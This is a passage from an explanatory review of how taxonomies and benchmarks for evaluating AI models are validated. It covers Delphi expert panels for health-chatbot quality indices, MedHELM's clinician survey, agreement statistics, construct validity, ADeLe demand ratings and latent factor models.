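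Other studies define consensus by the spread of the ratings. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) required an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) of at most 1 and a standard deviation of at most 1.5. The two kinds of threshold can give different results, so a claim of consensus means little unless the rule is stated. Suppose ten experts rate a category from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 count as endorsement, and six of them give it a 4 and four give it a 3. The spread is small enough for consensus, but only 60% endorse the category, so it fails both of the surgeons' thresholds.

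### A Delphi study of health chatbots

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to build a taxonomy for language-model chatbots that give health advice. The draft had three domains, seven dimensions and 34 components, which they call primary, secondary and tertiary indicators. Each domain represents a stakeholder group: health consultation capability for medical professionals, user experience for patients, and ethics and compliance for regulators.

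Sixteen experts in China rated the draft, and 15 of them rated the revised version. They scored every indicator from 1 to 5 on importance, feasibility (how easily testers could collect the data) and sensitivity (how much the indicator affects the results). To be kept, an indicator needed a mean of at least 3.50 and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.25. An indicator with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 would just fail.

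After the first round, the research team dropped seven components and added one, on privacy terms, which left 28.

| Dropped component | Mean importance | Mean feasibility | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the chatbot's questions | 4.63 | 4.19 | Poor feasibility |
| Appropriate number of exchanges | 4.31 | 4.19 | Poor feasibility |
| Range of diseases covered | 4.25 | 4.38 | Low importance and sensitivity |
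| Professional use of medical terms | 4.25 | 4.44 | Overlaps with accuracy of treatment recommendations |
| Personalised treatment recommendations | 4.56 | 4.13 | Low value for evaluation |
| Data and system security | 4.94 | 4.19 | Concerns the underlying model, not a main focus |
| Assessment of treatment risks | 4.94 | 4.44 | Overlaps with reasoning about health problems |

The numerical cut-offs did not remove anything. The team dropped seven components after reading and discussing the experts' comments, as its published method allows, although all seven had passed both cut-offs. Six other indicators failed the cut-off for variation, but the team kept them for the second round, where they passed.

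Some of the reasons given for the changes are hard to reconcile with the ratings. The team dropped two components for poor feasibility, although both scored 4.19 on feasibility, the same as "completeness of user information collection", which it kept. It also kept the ability to diagnose complex diseases, which had the lowest feasibility score of any component, 3.80. Data and system security was dropped despite tying for the highest importance score among the components, and someone choosing a chatbot for patients might well want it included. Readers can raise these objections only because Liao and colleagues published the ratings and reasons for every change, which few builders of taxonomies do.

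How far the experts agreed is also open to question. Liao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares the order in which experts rank the items. *Strategic equity compensation*, a Delphi study of company share awards, gives the formula:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of experts and n is the number of items. S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank total and the average total. For example, if three experts rank three items and the totals are 4, 6 and 8, the average is 6, so S is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and W is 96/216, or 0.44. W is 1 if all experts give the same order and 0 if all items receive the same total.

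In the health chatbot study, W was between 0.13 and 0.20 in both rounds. Liao and colleagues call this a high level of agreement because the results were statistically significant, but significance only shows that the experts agreed more than they would by chance. The average correlation between two experts' rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is only about 0.07 for importance in the second round, where W was 0.13.

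The experts rated nearly every indicator highly, with second-round importance means between 4.21 and 5.00, so there was little to rank them by. They agreed that almost all the indicators matter but had almost no shared view of which matter most. The ratings reasonably support including the 28 components but give little support for any ordering of them.

Gu and Wang (2026), in *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*, ran a similar study at the same university, Capital Medical University in Beijing. Twenty experts rated indicators from 1 to 10. An indicator needed a mean importance of at least 7, top marks from more than 20% of the experts and a coefficient of variation below 0.25. The first round cut 26 components to 21. In an online meeting before the second round, the panel merged eight components into four, and the process ended with 17. Agreement was higher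 here (W rose from 0.263 to 0.339), although a meeting reduces the anonymity the method is supposed to provide.

The two teams studied the same kind of product but built different taxonomies. Gu and Wang adapted their five domains (assurance, reliability, human-likeness, tangibility and responsiveness) from SERVQUAL, a standard model of service quality. Liao and colleagues used SERVQUAL only for user experience, and they have a separate domain for ethics and compliance, with components for bias and hallucination (made-up information). Gu and Wang have no component for either, and they put privacy under reliability. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, which draws on questions from published frameworks, has a third set of top-level headings, one of which combines safety, privacy and fairness.

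Much of this difference existed before either panel voted. Both panels kept every domain in the draft and made their changes at lower levels. A Delphi panel can reject a domain, but people rating a list mostly improve that list, so whoever writes the first draft still largely chooses the top-level categories.

### MedHELM and its clinicians

MedHELM applies the approach of Stanford's HELM framework to medicine. The three levels of its taxonomy are categories, subcategories and tasks, which correspond to domains, dimensions and components. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) started from tasks identified in an earlier *JAMA* review of medical AI studies and, with one clinician, regrouped them by their function in medical work. The draft had five categories, 21 subcategories and 98 tasks. Each task had to be something that care providers routinely do, and the categories were meant to overlap as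 little as possible.

Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties then completed a survey of about half an hour. They assigned each of the 21 subcategories to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of their answers matched the team's. They also rated how comprehensive the taxonomy was, from 1 (covers very few routine medical tasks) to 5 (covers all of them). The mean was 4.21, with a standard deviation of 0.675 according to the journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026). The clinicians left 107 comments, which the team used to clarify definitions and expand the taxonomy to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

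| Category | Who does the work | Subcategories | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Clinicians, nurses and other practitioners | Supporting diagnostic decisions; planning treatments; predicting risks and outcomes; providing clinical knowledge support | List possible diagnoses; check drug interactions |
| Clinical note generation | Providers, scribes, documentation specialists | Documenting patient visits; recording procedures; documenting diagnostic reports; documenting care plans | Write progress notes; write imaging reports |
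| Patient communication and education | Providers, coordinators, educators | Providing education resources; delivering personalised instructions; patient–provider messaging; enhancing accessibility; facilitating engagement | Triage messages; translate content |
| Medical research assistance | Researchers and epidemiologists | Conducting literature research; analysing research data; recording research processes; ensuring research quality; managing enrolment | Summarise papers; match patients to trials |
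| Administration and workflow | Administrators, staff, billing specialists | Scheduling resources and staff; overseeing financial activities; organising workflow processes; care coordination and planning | Schedule appointments; estimate patients' costs |

The clinicians answered once, and the team describes no round in which the clinicians saw each other's ratings or scored the expanded version, so this was a review rather than a Delphi study.

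The 96.7% match rate is impressive, but the exercise was fairly easy. If all 29 clinicians placed all 21 subcategories, about 589 of their 609 placements matched. Random guessing among five categories would have matched about 122. However, many of the subcategory names indicate the right category. In the final taxonomy, four of the five subcategories under medical research assistance contain the word "research". Three of the four under clinical note generation begin with "documenting", and the draft called that category clinical documentation. If the draft's subcategories had similar names, someone with no medical training could have placed many of them correctly.

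The result shows that people who are given the five category names can work out where each subcategory belongs, so a hospital manager looking for results on discharge instructions will probably look in the right place. The journal version goes further and suggests that the taxonomy captures how healthcare professionals think about their work. To test that, the team would have had to give clinicians the tasks without headings, let them form and name their own groups, and compare those groups with the taxonomy.

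The exercise also left out the next level down, the individual tasks, where confusion is most likely. For example, handling messages about appointments is under patient communication, but scheduling appointments is under administration. Explaining insurance and billing to patients is also under patient communication, while estimating their out-of-pocket costs is under administration. Clinicians might disagree about where these tasks belong much more often than about whether literature research belongs under research.

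Sorting also could not reveal a missing category. If the team had forgotten administration, clinicians could have sorted the remaining subcategories just as accurately. The evidence on completeness comes from the rating of 4.21 and the comments, and these suggest that the draft had gaps. The final version has 23 more tasks, nearly a fifth of its total, although some may be old tasks that the team divided. A list can evidently get a good rating for comprehensiveness and still have a lot missing, because it is easier to recognise tasks on a list than to think of missing ones.

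Finally, the survey covered the categories but not the 37 benchmarks now attached to them, which MedHELM uses to rank models. Clinicians can agree that writing visit notes belongs under clinical note generation but disagree about what makes a good note. In a separate part of the project, 20 clinicians rated 56 model responses for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Their average agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement.

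### Measuring agreement and relevance

MedHELM's 96.7% compares clinicians with an answer key that the builders wrote. Anyone who uses a taxonomy to label benchmarks or research papers, as Fudan's team did, also needs to know whether two people working separately would choose the same labels. The raw percentage of matching labels can flatter them, because people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

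κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose two people label 100 test items as "reasoning" or "knowledge", and both use each label half the time. By chance they would both choose "reasoning" on 25% of items and both choose "knowledge" on another 25%, so pₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 80 items, pₒ is 0.8 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

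Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose the same two people again agree on 80 items, but each labels 90 items "knowledge" and only ten "reasoning". Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. The negative value reflects a real disagreement, because these totals mean all 80 matches were on "knowledge" and the two people never agreed on a "reasoning" item.

Skewed labels can also make comparisons between kappas misleading. İyigün and colleagues asked three language models to rate the items that the spine surgeons had voted on. Each model matched the surgeons' level of agreement on 51% or 52% of the items, but a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.076 to 0.191. The models differed in how often they gave high ratings, and their ranking by kappa changed when the researchers grouped the ratings differently. Publishing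 the full table of who chose which label is safer than publishing kappa alone.

A high kappa shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions are good, since two people can apply a bad rule in the same way. The content validity index measures whether experts consider each component relevant to what the taxonomy is meant to cover. Experts usually rate relevance on a four-point scale, and the index for a component is the share of experts who give it a 3 or 4. A common minimum is 0.78 for panels of six or more. Smaller panels need unanimity or close to it, because three experts who each tossed a coin would all approve a component one time in eight.

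Researchers often average the index over all components to get a figure for the whole taxonomy. The average can hide a weak component. If nine components score 1.0 and one scores 0.4, the average is 0.94, though most of the panel considers the last component irrelevant. Because experts rate only the listed components, a taxonomy that omits half its subject could still score 1.0.

### Whose consensus?

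The main objection to expert review is that the consensus depends on who is on the panel. İyigün and colleagues raise this objection about the spine surgeons, 61% of whom were from Europe, and treat the surgeons' verdicts as expert opinion rather than a standard of clinical correctness.

The same objection applies to the medical taxonomies. Of MedHELM's 29 clinicians, 26 were from Stanford, and nine practised internal medicine. The panel had one paediatrician, one psychiatrist and no obstetrician. The journal version describes all 29 as physicians, but the taxonomy lists administrators and billing specialists as the people who do the work in one of its five categories. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that administrators helped to gather use cases, but the published ratings came from doctors, who may not know which parts of a billing office's work are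 missing from the taxonomy.

The panel of Liao and colleagues had seven specialists in health management and policy, one computer scientist and one medical ethicist. It had no patient representatives, although user experience is one of the three domains. Both chatbot studies report high "authority coefficients" for their experts, but these are based on the experts' own ratings of their familiarity with the subject and the basis for their judgements. The organisers' interests also matter, because the organisers decided what to drop. Some of the Liao study's authors work for ByteDance's health business, and the study lists a ByteDance health chatbot among the products of this kind. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but keeping panellists anonymous does not protect against organisers' interests.

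Agreement can also rise over repeated rounds without anyone changing their mind, if the people who disagree drop out. Of the 77 spine surgeons, 58 completed all three rounds. If 54 of the original 77 had endorsed an item and the 19 who left had all opposed it, support would have risen from 70% to 93%. There is no sign that this happened, but a study should report whether the people who left had voted differently from those who stayed.

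One reply is to recruit a mixed panel. This improves the comments more than the scores, since a billing specialist can point out a missing task that doctors might overlook. Suppose 15 of 16 experts rate a component 5 for importance and the only ethicist rates it 1. The mean is 4.75 and the coefficient of variation is 0.21, so the component passes both cut-offs that Liao and colleagues used. A lone specialist has almost no influence under such a rule, even on the subject they were invited to judge. Reporting each profession's ratings separately would at least show the disagreement.

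Organisers can also publish what the panel did not agree on. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), experts reached consensus on 29 of 48 items by the second round. They agreed on all seven items about how learning works and on none of the four about emotional dimensions. Between the second and third rounds, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same, so more rounds would probably have changed little. For an evaluation taxonomy, reporting these disagreements is more useful than listing only the agreed items, because a user who cares about a disputed component can decide to keep it.

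Both remedies still rely on opinion, but some claims about a taxonomy can be tested against data. A hospital could check completeness by randomly sampling the requests that its staff send to a language model and counting how many fit none of MedHELM's 121 tasks. If all 300 requests in a sample fit a task, the hospital could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such requests fall outside the taxonomy. That would be much stronger evidence than a rating of 4.21, though only for the uses that staff have already tried. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried their taxonomy in real settings. Until someone scores chatbots on it, nobody can tell whether components that the experts separated, such as the accuracy and the comprehensiveness of treatment recommendations, ever give different results.

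## How is a component turned into a test that measures it?

Experts can agree that a component belongs in a taxonomy and still disagree about how to test it. Bean and colleagues describe how a benchmark's builders start from a phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct), represent it with a task, score the task with a metric and use the result to support a claim. A mistake at any step can make the claim wrong, and readers can't detect the mistake from the score alone.

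### Deductive reasoning, link by link

In DeepMind's framework, deductive reasoning is an ability under the reasoning faculty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that could test it. Slightly reworded, the question is what follows about A and E if every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. Nothing follows, because the As and the Es could be the same things, overlap or have nothing in common. Suppose a tester writes 200 questions like this one, offers four answers to each and finds that a model gets 70% right.

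The tester first needs a definition of "deductive reasoning". The term could mean recognising a valid conclusion, producing one or building a long proof, and a model might do well at one of these and badly at another. It is also unclear whether a memorised answer counts. Where a term has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what it excludes, such as repeating memorised answers. Well-known benchmarks also lack agreed definitions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that the builders of MATH relate mathematical reasoning to problem-solving ability, while those of FrontierMath relate it to what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

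The task may also require skills other than deduction. The question about A and E needs little besides logic. If the tester replaces the letters with clauses from an insurance contract, the model also needs legal vocabulary and careful reading, and a wrong answer could come from a lack of either. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the AGIEval benchmark's Civil Service Examination questions, which are supposed to test logical reasoning but also require considerable competence in almost every other ability and field of knowledge the team rated. Answer formats can cause a similar problem. If a model deduces correctly 90% of the time but follows the required format only 80% of the time, and the two are independent, it scores 72%. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such extra skills separately and letting the model retry when only the format was wrong.

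Even a pure deduction task can have unrepresentative items. If all 200 questions have four premises, the score is weak evidence of how well a model handles arguments with 20. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on a benchmark made from them would not predict how models handle larger numbers.

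Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test items or something close to them. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, probably because some had learned from the originals. Developers can cause a similar problem without any leak. If they keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, those methods gradually become better suited to the benchmark than to the underlying ability. Testers can keep some items private and mark the published ones with a "canary string", a unique piece of text that makes leaked copies easier to detect.

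The metric can raise or lower a model's score without any change in its ability. With four answers to choose from, a model that works out a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 70% corresponds to working out only 60% of the questions. Bundling questions lowers the score. A model that gets 95% of simple deductions right scores about 60% if each item contains ten deductions and earns a point only when all ten are right.

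Finally, someone may read the score too broadly. It can show that the model chose the right answer to 70% of these four-premise questions, but that is far from enough evidence to say the model is fairly good at reasoning. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that a correct answer cannot show which ability produced it, because a model might treat the task as a classification problem. For example, if "nothing follows" is usually the right answer when a premise contains the word "some", a model could score well by looking for that word. The tester can check for this shortcut by writing items on which it fails, but there may be others the tester hasn't thought of.

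### Separating the definition from the test

Many of these faults are hard to find because the tester never wrote down what the test should measure. Wallach and colleagues propose a procedure, adapted from the social scientists Adcock and Collier, that has four levels linked by four processes. The levels are the "background concept" (everything people mean by a term), the "systematized concept" (one explicit definition), the measurement instruments and the measurements. The right-hand column below applies the procedure to deductive reasoning.

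| Process | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematisation | Narrows the background concept to a definition and lists observable signs of it | Deduction is identifying what must be true if the premises are. The signs are accepting valid conclusions and rejecting invalid ones |
| Operationalisation | Builds the instruments, such as items, scoring rules and instructions for annotators | Write arguments with two to ten premises, half of them valid, and a rule for scoring the model's verdicts |
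| Application | Chooses a population, samples from it and takes the measurements | Draw 200 arguments at random and run the model on them |
| Interrogation | Looks for evidence that the instruments and measurements are valid | Compare the scores with those from other deduction tests |

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instruments. For example, the builders of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped make them had to rely on their own understanding. They could differ on, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

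Writing the definition separately lets more people criticise it. Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring text that demeans social groups by counting linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal. People with disabilities could read the list of patterns and object that it omits calling them "inspirational", which would be much harder for them to notice in scoring code. Similarly, a logician with no programming experience could see that the definition in the table doesn't include producing a conclusion unaided.

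The procedure takes time, and testers often have to revise the definition when they run into practical problems with the instruments. Wallach and colleagues have heard the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" and that everyone uses them, but they argue that this is no longer enough because people now use these systems in many more real settings. Their position paper draws on examples and on social scientists' long experience of measuring contested concepts such as democracy. It does not include a trial comparing benchmarks built with and without the procedure.

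### Kinds of validity evidence

Testers can't check a model's deductive ability against a known value, so they have to rely on indirect evidence of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds, of which content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity matter most for checking a component.

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the important parts of a construct and nothing else. A logician could check whether the deduction items include conditionals and negations as well as statements about "all" and "some". Content validity also depends on how the tester combines the results. Half of the arguments in the example above are valid, so if the tester gives a point for each correct verdict, a model that accepts every argument gets 50% without showing any ability to tell valid arguments from invalid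 ones.

A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different constructs. Suppose models' scores on the letter questions correlate at 0.8 with their scores on deductions in story form, and at 0.3 with their scores on a vocabulary test. This pattern supports the label "deductive reasoning". If both correlations were 0.8, the letter questions might be measuring something much more general.

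Discriminant evidence is hard to obtain for language models, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at many. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations (one model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. A high correlation between two deduction tests is therefore weak evidence on its own that both measure deduction, since a deduction test and a chemistry test might correlate almost as highly.

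Predictive validity is the extent to which scores predict something outside the test. For example, a deduction score would have predictive validity if it predicted how often a model notices contradictions in real contracts. This is the most useful kind of evidence for a buyer, but it is hard to collect because someone has to measure the outcome too.

Zhu shows that discriminant and predictive evidence can support different conclusions. Four of the 12 benchmarks represent paid professional work or tasks in which a model acts through tools. These four did not form a distinct group, so they failed the discriminant test. Zhu then predicted scores on each of them from the remaining 11 benchmarks. A summary with several underlying abilities predicted the scores better than a summary with a single general ability, which suggests that the benchmarks contain information that one overall score misses.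 The gain was small, reducing the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores' variance is 1, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. Zhu also found the gain on the other eight benchmarks, so it does not show that "economic ability" is a separate ability. Because each predicted outcome was another benchmark score, the results do not show whether any of the scores predict performance at work.

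The other three kinds of evidence on Wallach and colleagues' list are easier to overlook. Face validity is whether the test looks reasonable, which anyone can judge but proves little. Hypothesis validity is whether the scores confirm something already known. For example, accuracy on deductions should normally fall as the number of steps increases. Consequential validity is about the effects of using the test, such as developers neglecting abilities it leaves out. Evidence of any kind applies to a particular purpose and population, so a test that works for comparing research models may need checking again before a law firm relies on it.

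### What 445 benchmarks report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark builders follow good practice. Their review, published in November 2025, began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a suitable new benchmark. The reviewers filled in a codebook, a fixed set of questions about each link in the chain, such as how the article defined its phenomenon and where its items came from.

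| Link | Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Task | Samples items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Task | Uses only convenience sampling (whatever data were readily available) | 12.3% |
| Task | Takes some items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Metric | Uses exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Metric | Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
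| Claim | Compares models with humans | 32.4% |
| Claim | Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Benchmark builders can also use sound methods other than random sampling. In 55.2% of the benchmarks, they used at least some targeted sampling, where they define the range of possible items and choose strategically within it. In 46.2%, they relied at least in part on filtering a larger collection by fixed rules. Both methods can produce a varied test, but without a random element the builders have no simple way to calculate how far the score might differ from the score on all possible items.

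Five in six of the benchmarks used no statistical tests. This is the most worrying of the figures, because leaderboards rank models on small differences. If two models score 82% and 78% on separate random samples of 200 items each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +12 percentage points, so the lower-scoring model could be the better one.

The 53.4% for construct validity is fairly generous because it includes cases where the builders only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Reviewers judged the claims consistent with the article's own definition in 435 cases, however, and inconsistent in only 18. Benchmark builders therefore seem to overclaim less often than one might expect. The broad readings may come mainly from people who quote the scores later, or from definitions so vague that almost any claim fits.

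Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 articles, and their mean agreement was 0.524 on a variant of kappa, about halfway from chance to perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but statistical testing could be common only if the reviewers were wrong very often. The review also leaves out everything published since 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

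Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, say what it excludes and measure any sub-components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, by controlling for other skills and for the effects of answer formats.
3. Build a representative set of items, check their quality and include variations that are known to trip models up, such as rewordings.
4. If the items come from an older dataset, report its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
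5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items private.
6. Compare models statistically, and report the sample size and the uncertainty.
7. Analyse errors to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity, including the choice of task and metric and the relevance to real uses.

Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K. Its builders wrote new items, used a large sample and compared models over several runs. They also acknowledged that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but didn't measure how much of each. They gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes would not hide its reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have designed the benchmark to let every model answer with an expression for the scoring software to calculate. They conclude that GSM8K is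 generally valid as a test of school mathematics questions, and that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Can a finite benchmark measure a general ability?

Some critics think no checklist will be enough to test very broad abilities. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general benchmarks to a picture-book museum from *Sesame Street* that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside.

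One of their main examples is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that researchers once used to track progress in "general language understanding". Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The final eight or nine tasks did not explore pragmatics (how context affects meaning) or handle negation properly. ImageNet's coverage was also uneven, with about 45% of its images in 2011 coming from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Companies still drew broad conclusions from such tests. In 2021 Microsoft called a model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, a milestone towards general AI.

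Raji and colleagues argue that adding more items would not help, because every dataset reflects particular places, times and choices. They accept benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. To study broader abilities, they suggest methods such as audits, error analysis and ablation (removing parts of a system to see what each contributes).

A finite test can still estimate generalized accuracy if its items are a random sample from a defined population. A tester can define a population such as "all syllogisms with two to ten premises", but nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language. Being finite is therefore a much more serious flaw in a test of a domain such as "language" than in a test of a narrow component.

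Defenders of general benchmarks can argue instead that an arbitrary choice of items matters less if scores reliably predict success elsewhere. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommends that the builders of a general benchmark measure how closely success on it is related to success on a range of real-world tasks. There is some evidence that scores on one test predict scores on another. According to *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), benchmark scores predict scores on similar test sets for the same task often enough that a mismatch can be a sign of contamination. Zhu also found correlations between scores on different tasks.

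This answers only part of the objection, because *Benchmarks as Microscopes* also warns that claims about reliability in real use often lack support. Correlated scores justify expecting a model that does well on one test to do well on another, but not saying that the model understands language, because the correlation could come from anything the tests have in common, including their format.

### ADeLe: rating what each item demands

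Zhou and colleagues try to make prediction possible for individual items. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates how much an item demands each ability in a fixed set, using 18 demand scales and one additional scale for guessing. The scales are the same for every benchmark, so items from very different tests can be compared.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking processes; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
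| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item has appeared before); volume (how long a competent person would need) |
| Guessing (1) | Unguessability (the chance that a guess is wrong) |

Each demand scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example items per level. The question about A and E might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling. The last three scales deal with faults described earlier: atypicality with contamination, volume with bundled questions, and unguessability with multiple choice. A question with four options has an unguessability of 75%.

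The team used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, because people would have taken far too long. This produced 289,944 demand ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample and settled their differences by the Delphi method. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with their consensus at 0.86 on average, and at 0.75 or more on every scale. This agreement does not show that the levels are correct, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the ratings as the requirements that "a fully competent solver" has to meet. A model that reaches the answer another way may not need all of those abilities.

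Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. To find a model's ability on one scale, such as logical reasoning, they take the items at each level for which no other demand is higher, and calculate the share that the model gets right. They fit a curve to these shares, which has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

Here d is the item's demand level, s is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. If s were 1, the model would answer about 79% of level-3 items and 33% of level-5 items correctly.

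The mix of items affects an ability score less than it affects an average. Llama averaged 62% on the natural science items. If a tester added many copies of the level-5 items, the average would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same and so would the ability score of 4.3. The effect of the item mix on averages helps explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, about a later version of the work published in *Nature*, reports that one model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second test is more demanding.

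The method doesn't completely isolate an ability, because an item's other demands can be as high as the one being measured. For example, a model may fail a level-4 logic item because it also requires level-4 knowledge. Estimates at the top of each scale are also uncertain because the battery has few very hard items. The fitting procedure assumes that success falls to zero at level 20, so ability estimates above 5 depend partly on that assumption.

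Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to predict its success on unseen items, using the 19 ratings as inputs. They compared these with one predictor based on word embeddings and another made by fine-tuning a small Llama model on the question text. The figures below are AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

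| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item, but it had seen others from the same task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The bottom row bears most directly on Raji and colleagues' objection, because it covers benchmarks that the predictor did not learn from. Demand ratings are still useful for prediction there, while word embeddings are almost useless. The predictions are less accurate than on familiar tasks, though, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Accuracy drops from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to the shortage of very hard items, and propose adding a further rubric for items above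 level 5.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. For the later version, which the *ADELE technical blog* dates to 2026, Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. For comparison, GPT-4o got 71% of the preprint's items right, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate for GPT-4o on those items.

Good predictions also don't validate each scale separately. Zhou and colleagues chose their abilities in advance, whereas factor models derive them from patterns in models' scores. They found that six of the specific scales predict success about as well as the full set. The ratings as a whole clearly contain information about what makes items hard, but showing that "logical reasoning" and "critical thinking" are different abilities in a model requires other evidence.

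## Do the categories match the way models' scores vary?

Researchers can test a whole taxonomy for convergent and discriminant validity by running many models on many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. If reasoning and language are separate abilities, scores on two reasoning tests or two language tests should correlate more strongly than scores on one of each.

Checking whether categories match the way models' scores vary matters most for taxonomies whose categories are meant to be abilities, such as DeepMind's and Fudan's. MedHELM's categories are kinds of work. Even if every model that was good at writing notes was also good at scheduling staff, these would still be different jobs, and a hospital might want a score for each.

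### The latent factor model

The standard tool is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to study human abilities. It treats test scores as the product of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus error:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores and f is the list of its levels on the factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The error e covers anything specific to one test, such as confusing wording.

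Suppose each test depends on only one factor, and all scores and factors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests of the same factor is then the product of their loadings. For tests of different factors, it is that product times the correlation between the factors. In an invented example, two reasoning tests (syllogisms and word problems) have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and two language tests (summaries and paraphrases) have loadings of 0.9 and 0.7.

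| Pair of tests | Product of loadings | Correlation if the factors correlate at 0.3 | Correlation if the factors correlate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms and word problems | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Summaries and paraphrases | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Syllogisms and summaries | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Syllogisms and paraphrases | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Word problems and summaries | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
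| Word problems and paraphrases | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

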